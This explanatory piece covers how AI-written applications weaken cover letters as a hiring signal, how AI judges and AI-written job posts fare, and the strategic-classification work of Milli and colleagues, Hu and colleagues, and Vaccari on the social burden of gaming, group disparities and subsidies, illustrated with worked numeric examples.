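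The number of interviews an employer can hold now depends less on recruiters' time. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel with 67,056 eligible applications. Human recruiters made the decisions, and AI interviewers led to more job offers, more new starters and better short-term retention than human interviewers did. The experiment compared two kinds of interviewer, so it doesn't show how much either adds to what an employer learns from a letter.

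A work history is harder to fake when a third party keeps it, as Freelancer does. On a résumé, it is only the applicant's claim until the employer checks it. Even a reliable record favours established workers, and Cui, Dias and Ye warn that the shift to reputation could shut out newcomers. First-time job seekers have neither reviews nor a long employment record, so they would suffer most if employers ignored letters and benefit most from a fair test.

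A former manager who gives a reference can describe work that the employer never saw, and has a reputation to protect. But the manager can also have a model write the letter, and may praise everyone. A phone call with specific questions about the applicant's work avoids the model-written letter and makes indiscriminate praise easier to notice. No replacement for the written application is permanently safe, since applicants will put their effort into whatever employers begin to trust. An employer should ask how much harder the new evidence is for a weak applicant to produce than for a strong one, and how quickly AI is closing that gap.

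### When the reader is an AI judge

The employers and evaluators in these studies were almost all human. The loss of information should carry over to AI judges, because it happens before anyone reads the letter. If strong and weak applicants send the same text, neither a human nor an AI can tell them apart by it. But AI judges may not adjust as human employers did. Employers on Freelancer began to discount tailored letters within a month, and those with hiring experience discounted them most. An AI judge with a fixed prompt keeps rewarding the same features until someone changes the prompt, the model or the weight given to its score.

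Galdin and Silbert provide some direct evidence because they used a language model as the judge. It scored each letter by answering nine questions, such as whether the writer understood the task. Letters from before ChatGPT averaged 5.2 out of 18, and later letters written with Freelancer's AI tool averaged 11.9. In 2022, these scores would have given an employer a modestly useful predictor of good work, but by 2024 they would no longer have predicted who did the job well.

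The scores also became more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 3.0 in the earlier period to 4.6 in the later one. An employer can't take this variation as evidence that an AI judge still works, since much of it may reflect who used which tool. Similarly, when ChatGPT graded the students' letters in the Dutch experiment using the recruiters' criteria, it gave higher marks to those it had helped write, without being told which they were. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns of a feedback loop in which AI makes applications more alike and evaluators come to prefer model-written text.

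AI judges can still extract claims from a letter, such as which systems an applicant has worked with, and compare them with other evidence. Applicants can also use letters to say what kind of work they want. Galdin and Silbert suggest that AI could improve this communication in less crowded markets, where applicants gain by finding a suitable job and not just by looking good for every job. On a platform where dozens of people compete for each task, applicants have little reason to admit that another job would suit them better.

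Scientific papers are less exposed than letters because they contain much of the work that reviewers are judging. Good prose may once have also signaled careful research, but none of these studies tests whether it did or still does.

An employer can test its AI judge by comparing the scores of people it hired with their later performance, separately for each year. If the link were as strong as it was on Freelancer before ChatGPT, several hundred hires would usually be enough to detect it.

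## The social cost of gaming and of defending against it

By comparing scores with later performance, an employer can learn how well it picks people, but not how much effort those people had to spend to get in. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure that effort with the social burden, the average least cost that qualified applicants must pay to be accepted:

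*B(f)* = E[ min { *c(x, y)* : *f(y)* = 1 } | *x* is qualified ]

The minimum is over every submission *y* that the rule accepts, and it is zero for an applicant whose original already passes. Milli and colleagues prefer this measure to applicants' net benefit because it doesn't assume that anyone responds optimally, so it includes the cost of getting in even for a qualified applicant who gives up. They leave out unqualified applicants because a wrong acceptance can harm the person accepted, such as a borrower who can't repay the loan.

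### Accuracy at the applicants' expense

Their main theorem is that any rule that is more accurate against gaming than the best non-strategic threshold also imposes a higher burden, provided that the effort of changing a submission is outcome-monotonic. This condition depends on a submission's likelihood, which is the chance that someone who originally had that submission is qualified. Moving to a submission with the same or a lower likelihood takes no effort, while moving to one with a higher likelihood always takes effort, and more effort the higher the likelihood is.

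The proof first replaces the rule with a threshold on the likelihood that an applicant is qualified. Applicants who need to change their submission choose the accepted one with the lowest likelihood, because it takes the least effort. Also accepting every submission above that likelihood therefore doesn't change who gets in or how much effort they make. If nobody gamed, the most accurate threshold would be one half. A lower threshold would only admit more people who are probably unqualified, so a threshold that does better against gaming must be higher. But a higher threshold requires more effort from the qualified people below it.

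In the 0-to-100 example with a price of 0.1 per point, a threshold of 60 is 80% accurate and imposes no burden. A threshold of 80 is 100% accurate, but qualified applicants are on average 5 points short of it, so the burden is 0.5, a quarter of the value of acceptance. A threshold of 70 is 90% accurate with a burden of 0.125, so it achieves half of the possible gain in accuracy with a quarter of the burden. The example doesn't quite meet the assumption, because everyone above 60 is equally certain to be qualified.

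Milli and colleagues recommend considering such intermediate thresholds. They also show that several thresholds can be Nash equilibria, and that the commitment solution has the highest burden among them. In the example, every threshold from 70 to 80 is an equilibrium. Retraining stopped at 70, which is the least accurate of these but burdens qualified applicants least. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) builds the compromise into training by adding a term for applicants' interests to the usual penalty for errors. It reports large social benefits for a small loss of accuracy.

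The theorem compares rules that don't randomise and holds the cost of each change fixed. In the same example, the lottery between 50 and 70 is 95% accurate, and qualified applicants bear an average burden of 0.125 to guarantee acceptance. A fixed threshold would have to be 75 to be as accurate, and its burden would be 0.28. Better evidence or checks on facts can also improve accuracy without making qualified applicants polish their applications further.

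### Groups that start lower or pay more

Milli and colleagues illustrated the theorem with 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. If each extra point takes everyone the same effort, creditworthy Black borrowers need more effort on average to reach a lender's threshold, and this gap widened as the researchers raised the threshold. They assumed the effort per point rather than measuring it, so the case study shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

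A gap in burden can also arise between groups with identical scores. If every change takes the first group *κ* times as much effort as the second, the gap is *κ* − 1 times the second group's burden. Raising the threshold increases that burden and therefore widens the gap.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, ask which group suffers from the scorer's mistakes. Suppose an extra point costs half of the applicants 0.1 and the other half 0.2. The right threshold is 80 for the first half and 70 for the second. Any threshold from 70 to 80 misjudges 5% of all applicants, and every mistake is either wrongly accepting someone who finds gaming easy or wrongly rejecting someone who finds it hard. Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for every threshold worth considering in their model.

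*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) looks for a rule that minimises the error rate of the worst-off group. In this example, that rule is a threshold of 75, which misjudges 5% of each half. The two halves still aren't equally well off, because one half's errors are undeserved acceptances and the other's are undeserved rejections.

### Subsidies that backfire

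Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing changes for the group that finds them harder can leave only the scorer better off. In their example, scores run from 0 to 1, acceptance is worth 1, and the two groups are equally large. Advantaged applicants are qualified if their initial score is at least 0.4, and disadvantaged applicants if theirs is at least 0.3. Without a subsidy, the scorer's best threshold is about 0.398. At that threshold, the scorer classifies every disadvantaged applicant correctly but wrongly admits advantaged applicants whose initial scores were between 0.272 and 0.4.

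If the scorer can subsidise the disadvantaged group, its best plan is to pay 44% of that group's costs and raise the threshold to about 0.546. Errors fall from 6.4% of all applicants to 2.4%. Some advantaged applicants lose their undeserved places, and others have to do more to get in. But disadvantaged applicants who started between 0.3 and 0.348 no longer get in, even though they are qualified. Even successful members of the subsidised group pay more. One who started at 0.35 pays about 0.99 with the subsidy, instead of 0.47.

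Subsidies don't always have this effect, and a scorer can avoid it by leaving the threshold unchanged. The effect also depends on what is subsidized. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) studies subsidies for real improvement that leave faking as hard as before. Under the paper's assumptions, these subsidies benefit the scorer, and large enough ones narrow the gaps between groups. Paying for a training course would be a subsidy of this kind, while providing a free letter writer is closer to the subsidy that backfired.

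### The burden as gaming becomes free

Cheap language models are like a subsidy for every applicant. The table uses the earlier version of the 0-to-100 example in which all applicants need the same effort to raise their scores by a given amount. The fourth column shows the average effort of all applicants, qualified or not.

| Price per point | Best threshold | Burden | Effort per applicant | Accuracy |
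|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 100% |
| 0.04 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.025 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 60% |

Halving the price from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the burden. Applicants can add twice as many points, so the scorer raises the threshold to 100, and qualified applicants have to add an average of 20 points instead of 5. The threshold can't go any higher, so further price cuts reduce the burden.

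The burden is 0.5 at prices of both 0.1 and 0.025, even though every decision is right at 0.1 and half of the people who get in at 0.025 are unqualified. Applicants also spend four times as much effort in total at 0.025, and three-quarters of it comes from unqualified applicants, whose effort the burden does not include.

Below 0.025, the most accurate rule is to reject everyone, and the burden has no finite value because no submission passes. An employer that has to hire somebody might keep the threshold at 100 instead. If gaming took no effort, everyone would then score 100 and the burden would be zero. The theorem would no longer apply, because it assumes that looking more qualified takes effort. The burden would also be an incomplete measure of harm, since a low value can mean either that a rule is easy on qualified people or that it no longer distinguishes them from anyone else.

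### Costs outside the burden

Wrong selections harm both the employer and the qualified people it passes over. In the simulated Freelancer market, for example, able workers lost jobs once there were no cover letters. Employers also have more applications to read. On Freelancer, dozens arrive within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. An AI judge can read them all cheaply, but that saves little if it picks the wrong people for a human to consider.

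Checking facts takes staff time, and a supervised test takes time from every applicant who attends, including those who don't get the job. Payments for writing tools leave applicants poorer, but the money goes to the seller, so Vaccari treats them as transfers. The tools use up resources only through the effort, computing and development behind them.

In science, the larger loss may be research that authors never do. Rewriting an abstract takes minutes, and if better presentation gets the paper accepted, the author has less reason to run a missing experiment or add a second dataset. The experiments on AI reviewers measured changes in scores, not what authors work on next, so the size of this loss is unknown.

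### When employers use AI to write job posts

Employers can impose similar costs on applicants. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment that offered randomly chosen employers on an online labour market an AI-written first draft of a job post. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of matches didn't rise. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* adds that posts written with AI were 15% less likely to lead to a hire, which roughly cancels the increase in posts.

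Some of the additional posts came from employers who had little intention of hiring and only wanted to see who was available. The posts were also more generic. An employer who needed a programmer with four years' experience in two particular languages might advertise for an experienced go-getter with a background in software. Before AI, a long, detailed post suggested that the employer was serious, because it took time to write. With AI, posts were all roughly the same length, and those that had taken the least time to write attracted more applicants.

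In *More, but Worse*, an earlier draft based on 181,962 first-time employers, Wiles and Horton (2024) count 106,565 additional applications that led to no additional hires. The 2025 version estimates jobseekers' losses at six times the value of the time employers saved on each post. Wiles suggests charging employers between ten cents and a dollar to use the tool, which might deter those with no real interest in hiring. A similar fee for applicants would reduce applications, but it would add to the burden on qualified people and be hardest on those with the least money.

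Résumé help had a better result in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, perhaps partly because that tool only corrected applicants' own writing. The two experiments also helped different sides of the market, applicants in one and employers in the other. Neither shows what happens when one model writes the job post and others write the applications.

### Waste without any loss of information

AI can leave society worse off even if employers can still identify every strong applicant. In Vaccari's model, the extra work strong applicants do to stand out can outweigh what AI saves on each piece.

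In the earlier polish example, a strong applicant without AI needed one unit of polish, at an effort of 0.4, to stand apart from weak ones. Now suppose a company sells a tool that cuts the effort per unit to 0.35 for a weak applicant and 0.25 for a strong one, and charges 0.15 per unit. Its computing costs are negligible. Effort and fees now total 0.5 per unit for a weak applicant, half of what recognition as a strong applicant is worth, so a strong applicant needs two units to stand apart. For these, the strong applicant puts in 0.5 of effort and pays the company 0.3, a total of 0.8. The company makes a profit and strong applicants put in more effort than before, but employers learn nothing more about applicants.

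Competition between sellers can increase this waste. If competition pushes the price close to zero, a weak applicant can produce a unit for 0.35, so a strong one needs nearly 2.9 units, and the effort rises to 0.71. A seller can also profit from making its tool easier for weak applicants to use, because strong applicants then have to buy more.

The result depends on how much work the tool leaves for applicants. If a unit took a strong applicant 0.05 of effort and a weak one 0.15, with a price of 0.35, two units would still be needed, but the strong applicant's effort would fall to 0.1. Workers on Freelancer sent most of their AI-written letters within a minute, so AI probably saves effort on cover letters overall. Vaccari's loss is more likely with scientific papers, because authors have to check a rewritten argument carefully.

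Vaccari also finds that more verification can leave employers with less information. In the example, 95% of applicants are strong. When employers offer no work trial, strong applicants buy AI help and write well enough to stand out. Suppose a regulator requires employers to offer a trial that requires effort worth 0.9 from a weak applicant. Strong applicants now need little writing on top of the trial, so the AI company can't sell them much. It earns more by adapting its tool and prices to weak applicants, who complete the trial and use AI to match the strong applicants' letters. Employers can no longer tell the two groups apart. A slightly longer trial, with effort worth 1, would separate them without any letter.

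This result is narrow. When 95% of applicants are strong, the employer loses little accuracy by rating everyone as average, and it wouldn't have paid for that trial voluntarily. The example is a weak reason to avoid checking, though it is a reason to ask how AI companies will respond to a required check.

### When effort also builds skill

Vaccari assumes that ability is fixed, so effort spent on signalling has no other use. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, study early careers in which this effort also builds skill. Workers can buy AI tokens, convert them into output and submit it as their own. Employers see the output and pay for the skill they expect the worker to have. When tokens are expensive, the least able workers buy none and behave as they did before AI. When tokens are cheap, these workers buy all the output they submit and do no work themselves.

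In both models, cheaper AI can raise the standard that able people must meet to stand out. A fall in effort saves resources in Vaccari's model, but it can leave workers less skilled in Cetemen and Ozdenoren's. The effort that Milli and colleagues would count as a burden may also be training. A student may learn a great deal by working through the argument of a first paper, though an applicant probably learns little about the job from an evening spent on a cover letter.

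### When cheap rewriting does more good than harm

Careless applicants make grammatical mistakes, but so do careful people writing in a second language. An employer that counts mistakes will therefore underrate a careful engineer who isn't a native speaker. This example, from Milli and colleagues, is also the best argument for rewriting applications with a language model. That engineer once had to pay an editor or accept worse odds, but a model can now correct the mistakes for free.

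Suppose one in five applicants in the 0-to-100 example loses 20 points for bad writing that has nothing to do with the job, and nobody games the score. With a threshold of 60, the employer wrongly rejects 4% of all applicants, the poor writers whose true quality is between 60 and 80. A rewrite that restores their 20 points and changes nobody else's score makes every decision correct. If it also adds 10 points for a quarter of the other applicants, the employer wrongly accepts 2% of all applicants, which is still an improvement. If it adds 10 points for half of the others, the error rate is back to 4%, but the errors are now wrongful acceptances. If places are limited, some of those acceptances would also displace qualified people.

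The gain for poor writers therefore outweighs the harm only if there are enough of them, or if rewriting does little to distort everyone else's scores. The experiment in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* found such a gain for writers from non-English-speaking countries, although accuracy fell overall. In Wiles and Horton's 2024 draft, AI help with job posts had a similar benefit. Employers from non-English-speaking countries received more applications, and the gap with other employers narrowed.

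For rewriting to do more good than harm, the job also must not require good unaided writing, the people who need help must have access to a capable model, and employers must give them credit for the result. If employers discount every polished letter, as they began to do on Freelancer, the engineer loses part of the benefit. Rewriting is most likely to help on balance when an application mainly has to convey facts that the employer can check, like the payroll experience that the accountant had buried in a long sentence.
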